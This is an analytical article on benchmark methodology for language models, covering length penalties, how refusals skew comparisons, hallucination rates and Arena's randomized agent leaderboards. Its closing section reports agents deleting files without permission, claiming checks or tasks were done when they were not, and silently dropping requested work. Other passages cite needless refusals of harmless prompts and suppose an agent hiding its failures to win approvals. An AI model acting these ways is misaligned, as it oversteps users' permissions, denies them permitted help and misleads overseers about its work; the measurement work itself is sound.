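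OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional partly because gains on it have predicted gains on OpenAI's other internal evaluations much better than gains on the older versions did. OpenAI could also use those evaluations as an outside check on the length penalty, by testing whether raw or adjusted scores predict their results better.

The penalty can also change which company's model scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, reports HealthBench Professional scores for models from several developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol 67.94 to 62.36 before adjustment and trails 57.76 to 59.08 after. At OpenAI's rate for this benchmark, 1.47 points per 500 characters, those deductions correspond to average answers of about 5,500 and 3,100 characters. Claude's answers met more of the physicians' criteria but took much longer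 to read, so a clinician could reasonably prefer either model's answers.

### Varying length on purpose

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the direct test. Its benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, includes 1,217 open-ended clinical tasks in Chinese. Physicians divided each expected answer into separate criteria and linked the medical claims to passages in guidelines or other sources. They weighted the criteria by clinical importance, regardless of how long an answer should be, and made sure no claim counted twice.

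The researchers then asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the tasks. Median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen. Scores rose with length in both models, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close to HealthBench's length penalty of 0.06 per 1,000 characters.

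With the model and the tasks held fixed, longer answers contained more of what physicians had asked for. Fully correcting scores for length at this rate would remove the credit for that content. Zhao and colleagues note that the slope reflects the instruction's effect on both length and content, and they present their adjusted ranking as a sensitivity analysis, not as a better ranking.

The adjustment is informative as a sensitivity analysis. On tasks built from real laboratory reports, all ten models kept their ranks. On the more standardised cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Baichuan-M4 stayed first with 0.658 either way, so no plausible adjustment for length would change the winner. Second place is less secure. The slope comes from two models and doesn't show whether Doubao uses its extra words as well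 as they do, which is the same problem as with B1 and B2.

The grader needs checking too. It agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments, and deciding whether an answer states a particular threshold depends less on taste than choosing the better of two answers. But all of those judgments concerned answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so this check would not reveal whether the grader is more lenient towards a wordier model. A transport test with physicians' labels for each model would reveal that difference.

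### Do experts and rubrics favour length too?

A defender of full correction can reply that none of this proves long answers are better, because experts may also like long answers, and a model may score well on a rubric by mentioning everything. Both objections have some force, the first against expert ratings and the second against rubric scores.

Experts who read two whole answers and choose one can be impressed by length, like other people. Suppose the experts in the worked example give padding a fifth of the credit they give substance. Their grades then rise by 0.6 per unit of length, and the judge's apparent excess shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. If the experts gave padding half credit, as the judge does, the excess would be zero and the judge would look unbiased. Like Arena's voters, experts can therefore show that a judge gives length more weight than they do, but not whether their own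 weight is right.

Physicians who write a rubric in advance haven't seen the answers, so an answer's length can't sway them. But a rubric can miss differences in quality. For example, a rubric for a patient with chest pain might give points for mentioning a blood clot in the lung. An answer that names the clot as the likely cause would then earn the same credit as one that lists it among fifteen possibilities, unless the rubric deducts points for the other fourteen. The long list would also have scored if the cause had been something else on it. Rubrics can also favor certain content. Med Evidence Bench gives points for naming a supporting source even though the prompts didn't ask for one, so a model can reach the right conclusion about a patient and still lose those points.

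The evidence so far is mixed on how much rubrics reward mere coverage. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a method of training medical models on rubric scores. This training shortened answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364, and training on human-written rubrics shortened them to 425. If listing everything were the easiest way to satisfy a rubric, answers should have become longer. The paper adds that short answers can still exploit a rubric in other ways.

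*MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system made up of several AI agents and reports how the system's scores on HealthBench Professional varied with answer length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, because they dropped items the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The prompts probably differed between these groups, so the figures don't isolate the effect of length. But they suggest that the first few thousand characters matter a great deal and later ones very little. A penalty that deducts the same amount for every character, and gives a bonus to answers below 2,000, doesn't match that pattern.

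MDIA's developers also responded to the penalty, much as the argument about incentives would lead us to expect. They set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and told the system to cut filler but never drug doses, score thresholds or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score improved. At OpenAI's penalty rate, that cut adds 4.7 points even if the answers get no better, so the improvement doesn't show whether clinicians gained anything beyond the time saved.

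Neither objection applies to verified correctness, but a unit test or a known final answer doesn't measure how clearly a response explains the result. If correctness rises with length for the same model and prompt, fully correcting for length clearly removes some real quality. If it doesn't, the longer answers may still help people who need to understand the result. Expert preferences are most informative when experts see no advantage in a model's longer answers. Any liking they have for length would favor those answers, so the extra words are probably padding.

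A task outcome can reflect both the benefit of information and the time it takes to read. For example, an evaluator could have clinicians treat simulated patients under a time limit, give each clinician answers from only one model, and compare how often clinicians choose the right treatment with each model. A model's result would fall if its answer left out a dose, or if the dose was on the second page and clinicians didn't find it in time.

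## Refusals: dropping, penalising or adjusting for unanswered prompts

Refusals are a different problem from length because evaluators can use an outside measure to grade an answer of any length, but a refusal gives them no answer to grade. An editor can cut 500 words of tax advice to 200 and find out whether it gets worse, but if the model replies that it can't give tax advice, the evaluator has no advice to compare.

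Medical statisticians call this truncation by death. A trial might compare two treatments by patients' quality of life after a year, but patients who have died by then have no quality of life to measure. *Causal Inference* gives the economic example of studying how job training affects hourly wages when some participants have no job. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes truncation from censoring, in which the outcome exists but nobody recorded it. For instance, a patient who moves abroad and leaves the trial still has a quality of life.

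Evaluators treat refusals in one of three ways, which answer different questions:

- Dropping refused prompts shows how good a model's answers are when it gives them.
- Counting refusals as losses shows how often people who use the model get a good answer.
- Adding a refusal term to the regression, as style control does for length and formatting, estimates how the models would compare if neither had refused.

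Researchers often drop refusals. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models were asked to edit social media posts, and some declined to edit posts that contained hate speech. The researchers removed the refusals "to avoid biasing our results". That is reasonable if the aim is to describe the edits. But it biases a comparison between models if one declines the most hostile posts and another edits them, because their averages then cover different sets of posts.

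### Two equally skilled models

Suppose a test has 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones. Models A and B would each get 90% of the easy prompts and 50% of the hard ones right. A answers everything and gets 54 + 20 = 74 right. B refuses 30 of the hard prompts, which are no harder than the other 10, and gets 54 + 5 = 59 right.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 74 of 100 (74%) | 59 of 70 (84%) |
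| Count them as failures | 74 of 100 (74%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |
| Use only prompts that both models answered | 59 of 70 (84%) | 59 of 70 (84%) |

Dropping refusals makes B look ten points better, but only because B refused most of the hard prompts and so isn't scored on them. Counting refusals as failures puts A 15 points ahead. This gap is the total effect of choosing A over B on the number of right answers, which is what matters to someone who can easily check an answer and discard a wrong one. Comparing the models only on the prompts they both answered shows, correctly, that they are equally skilled. But it leaves out the 15 right answers B would have given to the prompts it refused, and the 15 wrong answers it avoided.

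Adding only a refusal term to the regression gives B the same ten-point lead as dropping the refusals. Only B refuses, and a refusal is never a right answer, so the term fits B's 30 refusals exactly and the regression compares the models on the remaining responses. If the regression also includes the difficulty of each prompt, the models come out equal and the refusal coefficient is −0.5, which over 30 refusals amounts to the 15 lost answers. The loss then appears in the coefficient instead of B's score, and someone reading a leaderboard may never see that coefficient.

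That regression works because the ten hard prompts B answered are just like the 30 it refused. In real evaluations, the prompts a model refuses usually differ from the ones it answers. If a model declines every question about drug doses, its answers about history are weak evidence of how well it would have answered those questions. An evaluator could instruct the model to answer them anyway, but it may then behave differently from a model that was willing to answer without the instruction.

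### Prompts that both models would answer

The comparison on shared prompts is an application of principal stratification, a method that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin set out in 2002. It sorts subjects by what would happen to them under each treatment. For two models, this gives four groups of prompts: those that both models would answer, those that only A would answer, those that only B would answer, and those that neither would. An evaluator can compare the quality of two answers only where both models would give one:

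E[Y(B) − Y(A) | A and B would both answer]

In medicine, this quantity is called the survivor average causal effect, and the corresponding patients are called "always-survivors". *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces the idea to Robins in 1986. In the worked example, the effect is zero and applies to 70 of the 100 prompts.

Grouping prompts this way avoids the problem of bad controls because a prompt's group depends on how both models would respond to it. The group therefore stays the same when the evaluator switches from A to B, even if one model refuses the prompt and the other answers it.

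Doctors can't usually observe these groups, since each patient receives only one treatment. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that a randomised trial reveals the survival rate under each treatment but not who would survive under both, so the two groups of survivors may be different kinds of patients. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) calls comparing them anyway a "natural but crude temptation". The same problem arises when each chatbot user sees only one model. If A answers 90% of prompts and B answers 70%, the share that both would answer could be from 60% to 70%, and the logs don't show which prompts those are.

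A benchmark can avoid this by sending every prompt to both models. But models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals, Kireyev (2026) found that Vicuna-13b had both refused and answered the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. In a single run, the group such a prompt falls into would depend on luck, but several runs would show how often each model answers it.

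Even a perfect comparison on shared prompts leaves out every prompt that only one model would answer. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes the main alternative, a composite outcome that assigns a value to death. This outcome has a clear causal meaning, but it mixes a treatment's effect on survival with its effect on quality of life. Counting refusals as failures likewise mixes a model's willingness to answer with its skill. Evaluators can separate the two by reporting each model's refusal rate alongside the comparison on shared prompts.

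### Refusals in Arena's votes

Arena has used or proposed all three treatments. In an ordinary contest, Arena treats a refusal like any other response, so visitors decide how heavily to penalise it. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured that penalty in 49,938 contests, each with one prompt and two responses. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, then trained a classifier to recognise ethical refusals, which cite safety or morality, and technical refusals, which cite the model's own limits, such as a lack of live data. The classifier was right 88% of the time.

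| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Many of the ties presumably came from contests where both models refused. When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

This penalty is large enough to affect a ranking. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of their contests. At that rate, a model that is otherwise evenly matched with its opponents but refuses one prompt in ten would win about 46% of the time and trail by about 25 points on the leaderboard scale.

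Pasch also ran a regression that controls for which models competed, the length of each response and its similarity to the prompt. In this regression, an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points, which would put it below zero because normal answers win only 36% of the time. Linear regressions of a yes-or-no outcome can give impossible figures like this. Length is also a questionable control, because refusing usually makes a response short. The 4% figure is easier to interpret. It means that visitors almost never preferred a refusal to the other model's response to the same prompt.

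Low votes from users don't make the refusals wrong. The person voting is the person who made the request, and someone who wanted help with a crime will rarely reward a model for declining, while the crime's potential victims don't vote. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that model judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than users did, though not technical ones. A model that refuses often could therefore rank higher with an automated judge than with users, even if both rated its other answers identically.

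Arena has also offered a leaderboard category called "Exclude Refusal", which leaves out contests in which a model refused. Excluding a contest removes both models' results on that prompt, so the category in effect compares each pair of models only on prompts that both answered. This avoids the error that made B look ten points better in the worked example. But a model that refuses the requests it handles badly is never scored on them. B's score in this category would be the same even if it would have scored only 20% on the hard prompts it refused.

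Arena hasn't needed a refusal term for any of this, but when Li and colleagues introduced style control, they listed "common words associated with refusal" among the style features that a regression could include. This would treat declining a request as a matter of style, like using a heading. The regression would estimate how many votes models lose by refusing and then raise their scores to offset that loss, whether the request was for help with a robbery or with a joke.

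Refusal wording is also an unreliable measure because it varies between models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found apologies in 94% of GPT-4o's refusals, 4% of GPT-5.3's and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. An adjustment that counted apologies would therefore account for nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals and almost none of Claude's. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* used a language model to identify refusals because it found this worked better than matching keywords.

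### Questions a model declines to guess

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, tests whether they decline when they should. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report both the share of all questions each model got right and a "correct given attempted" score, which drops the questions the model didn't attempt.

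| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% |

Claude trails GPT-4o across all questions but leads when only attempted questions are counted. Claude may be better than GPT-4o at answering the questions it attempted, or it may have skipped the hard ones, as B did.

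The totals allow a rough check. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question and scored 38.2 points. If it only equalled Claude on the questions Claude attempted, it got 28.9 points from those and the other 9.3 from the 35% of questions Claude skipped, a success rate of about 27%. So if GPT-4o got fewer than 27% of the skipped questions right, it did better than Claude on the questions Claude attempted, and Claude's lead in the last column reverses. That is quite possible, because questions that one model skips are probably hard for others too. Comparing the two models' responses question by question would show whether the lead reverses.

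Wei and colleagues also combine the two scores into an F-score, their harmonic mean. This equals

F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it succeeds, 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the F-score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Claude's F-score was 35%, so any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right would have raised it on average. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and describe an alternative without it, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an unattempted question earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a number of points chosen by the evaluator.

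To set a penalty, the evaluator has to state how bad a wrong answer is. GPT-4o scores higher than Claude with no penalty, but Claude scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.38 points per wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, Claude scores −7.2 and GPT-4o scores −22.6. A student who will check every answer might choose a low penalty, and a pharmacist a very high one. With a penalty of 9, answering raises a model's expected score only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

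Letting users set the penalty for refusals would probably encourage guessing. In experiments reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinations (false answers presented as fact) than with refusals. Explaining occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but overall satisfaction was still slightly lower than when the system never refused.

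### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set the penalty at 1. Their benchmark, which comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. It tells models to answer only if they are confident. The main score is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

In the worked example, A scores 74 − 26 = 48 and B scores 59 − 11 = 48. They tie because A's right and wrong answers to the 30 prompts that B didn't answer cancel out. The index thus reflects a defensible value judgement that a coin-toss guess is as good as an admission of ignorance.

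Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which counts only the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

A's rate is 26/26 (100%) and B's is 11/41 (27%). The gap reflects a real difference in behaviour, since A always guesses and B often declines. But the two rates cover different sets of questions, because a model's knowledge determines which questions enter its denominator. A model that knows more has fewer questions left to get wrong, and those are likely to be harder.

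Recent results show how misleading it can be to compare models by hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67. The difference implies that it gets about 12% of all questions wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% on the original version, which is easier, but its accuracy was 16%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Someone asking the same mix of questions would therefore receive fewer false answers from Fable.

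Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates in v1.1, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that knows little can score well on this measure by declining almost every question. One that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Its index would be 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

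Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly no such model, but it gives fewer right answers than Fable as well as fewer false ones. Three settings of Fable have the top three index scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini's index can't be higher than that, so its accuracy can't be much above 66%. The choice between them depends on how harmful a false answer would be, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

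The rate is most useful for comparing models that know about the same amount. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose only slightly, so most of the drop must come from replacing wrong answers with partial answers or admissions of ignorance.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama's rate was lower because it declined more questions. If hallucinations are penalised at all, Llama scores higher.

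The hallucination rate also has the practical advantage that adding easy questions hardly changes it. A question that every model gets right raises their accuracy but isn't counted in the rate. The drawback is that the rate compares models only on their failures, as do scores for AI agents that count only what happens after an error.

### Which refusals should count against a model

Whether a refusal is a failure depends on the prompt, whereas a wrong answer to a factual question is always a failure. If someone asks for help poisoning a neighbour, the evaluator should score a refusal as a success. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, a refusal is a failure. Penalising both refusals equally would give a model that helps with the poisoning a better score on that prompt than a model that declines.

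Deciding which refusals are justified is harder in practice. Pasch ran the prompts behind ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. This suggests many of the refusals were needless, although an automated tool also misses some harmful requests. The refusals won 11% of contests on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, so visitors were somewhat more accepting of them when the request was clearly sensitive.

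When users judge whether a refusal was appropriate, they may give little weight to why someone made the request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. Participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. A written policy that reviewers apply to the prompt alone is a better basis for deciding which requests a model should decline.

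Among ethical refusals, Pasch found that responses one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often, and suggests that longer refusals may include reasons or alternatives. If someone asks about an illegal drug and the refusal includes information about legal treatment, the extra words are helpful, but a length correction would remove some of the credit for them.

Some answers are missing because of technical failures rather than refusals. A server failure is closer to censoring than to truncation, because the model would have answered if the server had worked. The evaluator can run the prompt again. Dropping failed runs is safe only if the failures are unrelated to the prompt. If a model tends to run out of time on long mathematical problems, dropping the timeouts removes its hardest prompts, just as dropping B's refusals did.

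Filters outside the model can also block an answer. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that commercial models' web interfaces consistently applied stricter moderation than their APIs. A developer comparing models through an API should leave out the website's filter, but a school choosing a chatbot should include it because its pupils will encounter it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* excludes refusals that come from the service rather than the model, which suits a study of how models phrase refusals.

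A judge model can also fail to respond. Kireyev used a language model to label refusals, but OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the labelling requests. Dropping those conversations would have removed some of the riskiest prompts, so Kireyev used a second classifier to label them.

### Sorting prompts before the models answer

A prompt's harmfulness, like its topic, is a sound control because the user determines it before any model responds. Sorting prompts by harmfulness also lets an evaluator report justified and needless refusals separately.

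For example, suppose a test has 20 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones, and two models each refuse 20 prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| C | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 |
| D | 2 of 20 | 18 of 80 |

Models C and D have the same overall refusal rate, so an adjustment for refusals would treat them alike. Sorting the prompts by whether they should be refused shows that C mostly refuses prompts it should refuse, while D mostly refuses prompts it should answer.

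Now suppose the evaluator wants to measure safety, and both models give dangerous help whenever they answer a harmful prompt. C answers 2 of the 20 prompts and D answers 18. If the evaluator drops the refusals, both models give dangerous help in 100% of the remaining cases and appear equally unsafe. The difference disappears because refusing is the safety behaviour the test was supposed to measure.

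The labels have to come from the prompts alone. If the evaluator instead marks a prompt as harmful because several models refused it, the labels depend partly on the behaviour of the models being tested. A model that refuses too much could then have some of its needless refusals counted as justified.

Kireyev used conversation logs from 15 models to test whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. For Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompt and a moderation score, the difference shrank to about 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. Refusals were concentrated on risky prompts, and people who sent such prompts tended to leave early whatever the response. In 7 of the 13 sets of logs with enough data, refusals significantly reduced the chance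 of another message, by 3 to 17 points.

These adjusted figures estimate how a refusal affects a user, not which model is better. They also depend on which outcome is measured. For one set of GPT-3.5 logs, the estimate was +8 points, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. In those logs, 78% of the messages users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request, so counting every further message as satisfaction would have made it look as if users liked refusals.

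Sorting prompts doesn't help when a model's behaviour leaves too little to compare. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in its logs, often so predictably that Kireyev had few similar answered prompts to compare them with, which made the estimate too imprecise to use. This overlap problem is worst for the models that refuse most.

Prompt harmfulness can also become a bad control when users know which model they are talking to. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, treat sending a risky prompt as a choice that refusals can influence. If people learn that a model refuses such requests and take them elsewhere, its refusals partly determine which prompts it receives. Sending every model the same fixed set of prompts prevents this.

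## Randomly assigning models in live use

A live service can't send every model the same prompts, because people bring their own work and rarely repeat it for a second model. But it can pick the model at random, so that no model attracts a particular kind of user or task. Arena has done this since June 2026 in Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps using tools such as web search and the bash command line. Arena picks each session's main model at random, and the user doesn't learn which one it is.

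In a single week, Arena (2026) counted 128,244 sessions, with about 16.5 tool calls in each on average. Users see only one agent at a time, so there are no pairwise votes and no Bradley-Terry model. Arena instead scores what happens during the session. At launch it used five measures, which it calls signals:

- Confirmed success: whether the user's last click on a task approved or disapproved the work.
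- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints.
- Steerability: whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it.
- Bash recovery: how many more commands the agent needed after a failed one before a command worked.
- Tool hallucination: whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist.

### A difference from the average model

On each signal, a model's score is the average outcome of the sessions that drew it, minus the average outcome of a baseline mix in which every model is equally likely. As a formula,

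score(m) = Σₘ wY / Σₘ w − Σ wY / Σ w

Here Y is a session's outcome, Σₘ is a sum over the sessions that drew model m, and Σ is a sum over all sessions. The weight w is the probability of drawing that session's model under the baseline mix, divided by its probability in the actual draw. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight. The headline score is the plain average over the signals.

The weights matter when Arena changes how often it draws a model. Suppose two equally skilled models, A and B, share 1,000 sessions in July and 1,000 in August. Both succeed at 50% of July's jobs and 70% of August's, which are easier. If the draw picks A for 80% of the July sessions and 20% of the August ones, A's unweighted success rate is 54% and B's is 66%, because the month is a confounder. With the weights, each of A's July sessions counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each of its August sessions as 0.5/0.2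 = 2.5. Both months then contribute equally, and both models score 60%.

Arena's first published scores ranged from +10.7% for GPT-5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. The baseline cancels out when two models are compared, so GPT-5.5 led Grok by 35.8 points. Arena (2026) explains in its user guide that adding a strong new model raises the average and so lowers every other model's score. The gaps between existing models don't change.

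### Why no adjustment for length is needed

Random assignment takes no account of the user or the job, so on average A's sessions differ from B's only in what the model did and what followed from it. The average difference in outcomes is the total effect of using A instead of B, including effects through longer answers, extra tool calls and users losing patience. To estimate it, Arena doesn't have to assume how length affects outcomes or match sessions by length. The only overlap it needs is for every model to have a chance of being assigned.

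Adjusting for the number of steps would reintroduce the bad control. An agent that tests its code before finishing takes more steps and delivers better code, and comparing agents at equal step counts would remove some of the credit for that. Arena instead reports cost and time next to the score, so readers can weigh them against each other. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) leads with 1,487 points, at a median of $33.11 and one hour per task. Gemini 4 Carbon (High) has 1,291 points, at $2.17 and 17 minutes.

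The random draw does not identify a direct effect, such as the gap in success between two models at equal steps. If A takes 10 steps per job and succeeds half the time, while B takes 20 steps and succeeds 65% of the time, the total effect is 15 percentage points. The gap at equal steps could be zero, if A would do as well as B given 20 steps, or still 15 points, if B's extra steps achieve nothing. The sessions would look the same either way, because Arena randomised the model but not the number of steps.

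Arena may switch to another model if a response seems likely to fail and break the session, which complicates the comparison. Medical trials usually count patients under the treatment they were assigned, regardless of what they took, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. The same rule would keep Arena's comparison fair, though a model that fails often would get credit for its replacement's responses. Dropping the switched sessions would be worse because it would exclude failures, especially those of the model that fails most often. Arena's guide doesn't specify which rule applies.

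### When careful models earned no credit

Random assignment makes all of model A's sessions comparable with all of model B's. It can't make subsets of those sessions comparable if the models' behaviour determines which sessions are included. Two of the five signals used such subsets. Steerability covered only what happened after a user's correction, and bash recovery covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so a model got no credit for avoiding the mistake.

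Suppose a careful and a careless model each do 100 jobs, 10 of which are hard. Both get the hard jobs wrong at first, and both repair 5 of them after the user's correction. The careful model makes no other mistakes, but the careless one also gets 30 easy jobs wrong and repairs 27 of those.

| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Right the first time | 90 | 60 |
| Corrected by the user | 10 | 40 |
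| Repaired after the correction | 5 | 32 |
| Steerability under the old rule | 50% | 80% |
| Right in the end | 95 | 92 |
| Share of all turns the user accepted | 86% | 66% |

The careless model scores 30 points higher than the careful one under the old rule, although the two are equally good at repairing hard jobs and the careful model finishes more jobs correctly. The careless model's slips on easy jobs raise its average. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate has the same flaw.

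Arena changed the rule on 30 September 2026 because, it said, the newest models need fewer corrections and the old score gave them no credit for this. Steerability now covers every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections still lower the score more than a single correction that the model resolves at once. The last row of the table is a simple version of the new rule in which every turn counts equally.

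The bash signal changed on 12 October and became "bash reliability". The old version measured only how quickly an agent got back to a working command. Suppose a careful agent runs 100 commands and hits one difficult error, which takes four more commands to get past. A careless agent also runs 100 commands but mistypes 20 of them, and each time the next command works. The careless agent does better on the old score because it recovers in one command instead of four. The new score is the share of commands that fail, which is 4% for the careful agent (the original error and three failed repairs) and 20% for the careless one.

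Arena also found that the old score counted any successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure. Its rules for spotting failures also made mistakes, such as flagging searches that correctly found nothing and missing errors inside chained commands. A language model now judges whether each failure was the agent's fault. This is probably more accurate, but the score now depends on that judge being equally strict with every model. In September, Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. The bias may be smaller when a judge only decides whether the agent caused a failed command.

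### Which denominators the model still controls

Both new rules are clear improvements, but a model still influences how many turns and commands it is judged on. Suppose one agent does a job in 10 commands, one of which fails, and another uses 40 commands, two of which fail. The second has half the failure rate but twice as many failures per job. Counting failures per session would avoid this problem, because random assignment alone determines which model gets each session. However, this count would favour an agent that gives up early, so evaluators would have to report it alongside a measure of completed work.

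| Signal | What the score covers | How the model can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion (formerly confirmed success) | Final approvals and disapprovals of tasks | By changing which users click |
| Praise versus complaint | Users' praise and complaints, task by task | By changing which users comment |
| Steerability, old rule | Responses to corrections | By making more or fewer mistakes |
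| Steerability, new rule | All turns Arena can judge | By splitting work into more turns |
| Bash recovery, old rule | Sessions with a failed command | By making more or fewer mistakes |
| Bash reliability, new rule | All bash commands | By running more commands |
| Tool hallucination | Tasks | Only through how many tasks users go on to set |

Counting only the tasks where users click could rank the worse model first. Suppose D completes 80 of 100 tasks and E completes 60. Users approve a quarter of the completed tasks, disapprove half of the failed ones and don't click on the rest. Among tasks with a click, D's success rate is 20 out of 30 (67%) and E's is 15 out of 35 (43%), so the better model leads. But if E hides its failures well enough that users disapprove only a tenth of them, its rate rises to 15 out of 19 (79%) and it overtakes D. Arena could recover the missing verdicts by asking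 a random sample of the users who didn't click.

### The November 2026 update

On 18 November, Arena replaced the leaderboard with the Agent Arena Index, which weights four signals equally: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Arena dropped tool hallucination, the signal whose denominator a model could influence least.

The scale also changed. Arena's earlier *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* gave Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) +20.35% and GPT-6 Astra (Max) +15.15%, which readers could take as distances from the average model. The Coding Index gives the same two models 1,380 and 1,279 points. These scores show the models' order and relative distance, but readers can't convert them into a difference in outcomes without knowing how Arena scaled them.

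The choice of signals affects the ranking at the top of the Coding Index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) is slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 (Max) on task completion, 1,346 to 1,338, but trails by 158 points overall, so Fable's lead must come from the other three signals. That lead may well be real, since a model that needs fewer corrections and breaks fewer commands is better to work with. But it depends on the signals Arena had to redefine a few weeks earlier, and on a comparison of praise and complaints that leaves out the views of users who gave neither.

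Arena's guide, which also dates from 18 November, still describes steerability as the rate of successful fixes after a correction, and in one place describes bash reliability as the number of retries after a failure. The changelog gives detailed reasons for abandoning both definitions, so these descriptions are probably out of date. Anyone who relied on them would wrongly take a high steerability score to mean that a model is good at fixing its mistakes, when it may have made few mistakes to fix.

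For the Coding Index, it is safe to classify sessions by the user's opening request, because that request comes before the model responds. Classifying them by what they ended up containing would be unsafe, since a model that answers a planning question by writing a program would move that session into the coding group. The task categories in Arena's June data describe the user's main intent, which is close to classifying by the opening request.

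### The Alignment Index

On 8 October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which tracks three kinds of misbehaviour across 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted. False attribution means ascribing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and deceptive completion means claiming that an unfinished task is done. Arena found that newer generations did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

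These definitions don't specify the denominators, and for deceptive completion the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model claims to have finished 90 of 100 tasks, 9 of them falsely, while another claims to have finished 40 of 100, 6 of them falsely. The first model's rate of false claims is lower per claim (10% against 15%) but higher per task (9% against 6%). The rate per claim measures how far a user can trust a model that says "all done". Only the rate per task, or preferably per session, compares the models on the work randomly assigned to them.

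Evaluators face a similar choice with unauthorised actions, which they can count per action or per job. An agent that takes three times as many actions per job as another, and twice as many unauthorised ones, is safer per action but more dangerous per job. Someone who hands over a whole job bears the risk of every action in it, so adjusting for the number of actions would understate their risk.

One measure in Arena's June data has a better denominator, because it is limited to opening requests with several explicit parts, and the user decides how many parts a request has before the agent does anything. Agents covered all the parts in 58% of these requests, left one incomplete in 34% and silently dropped one in 8%.

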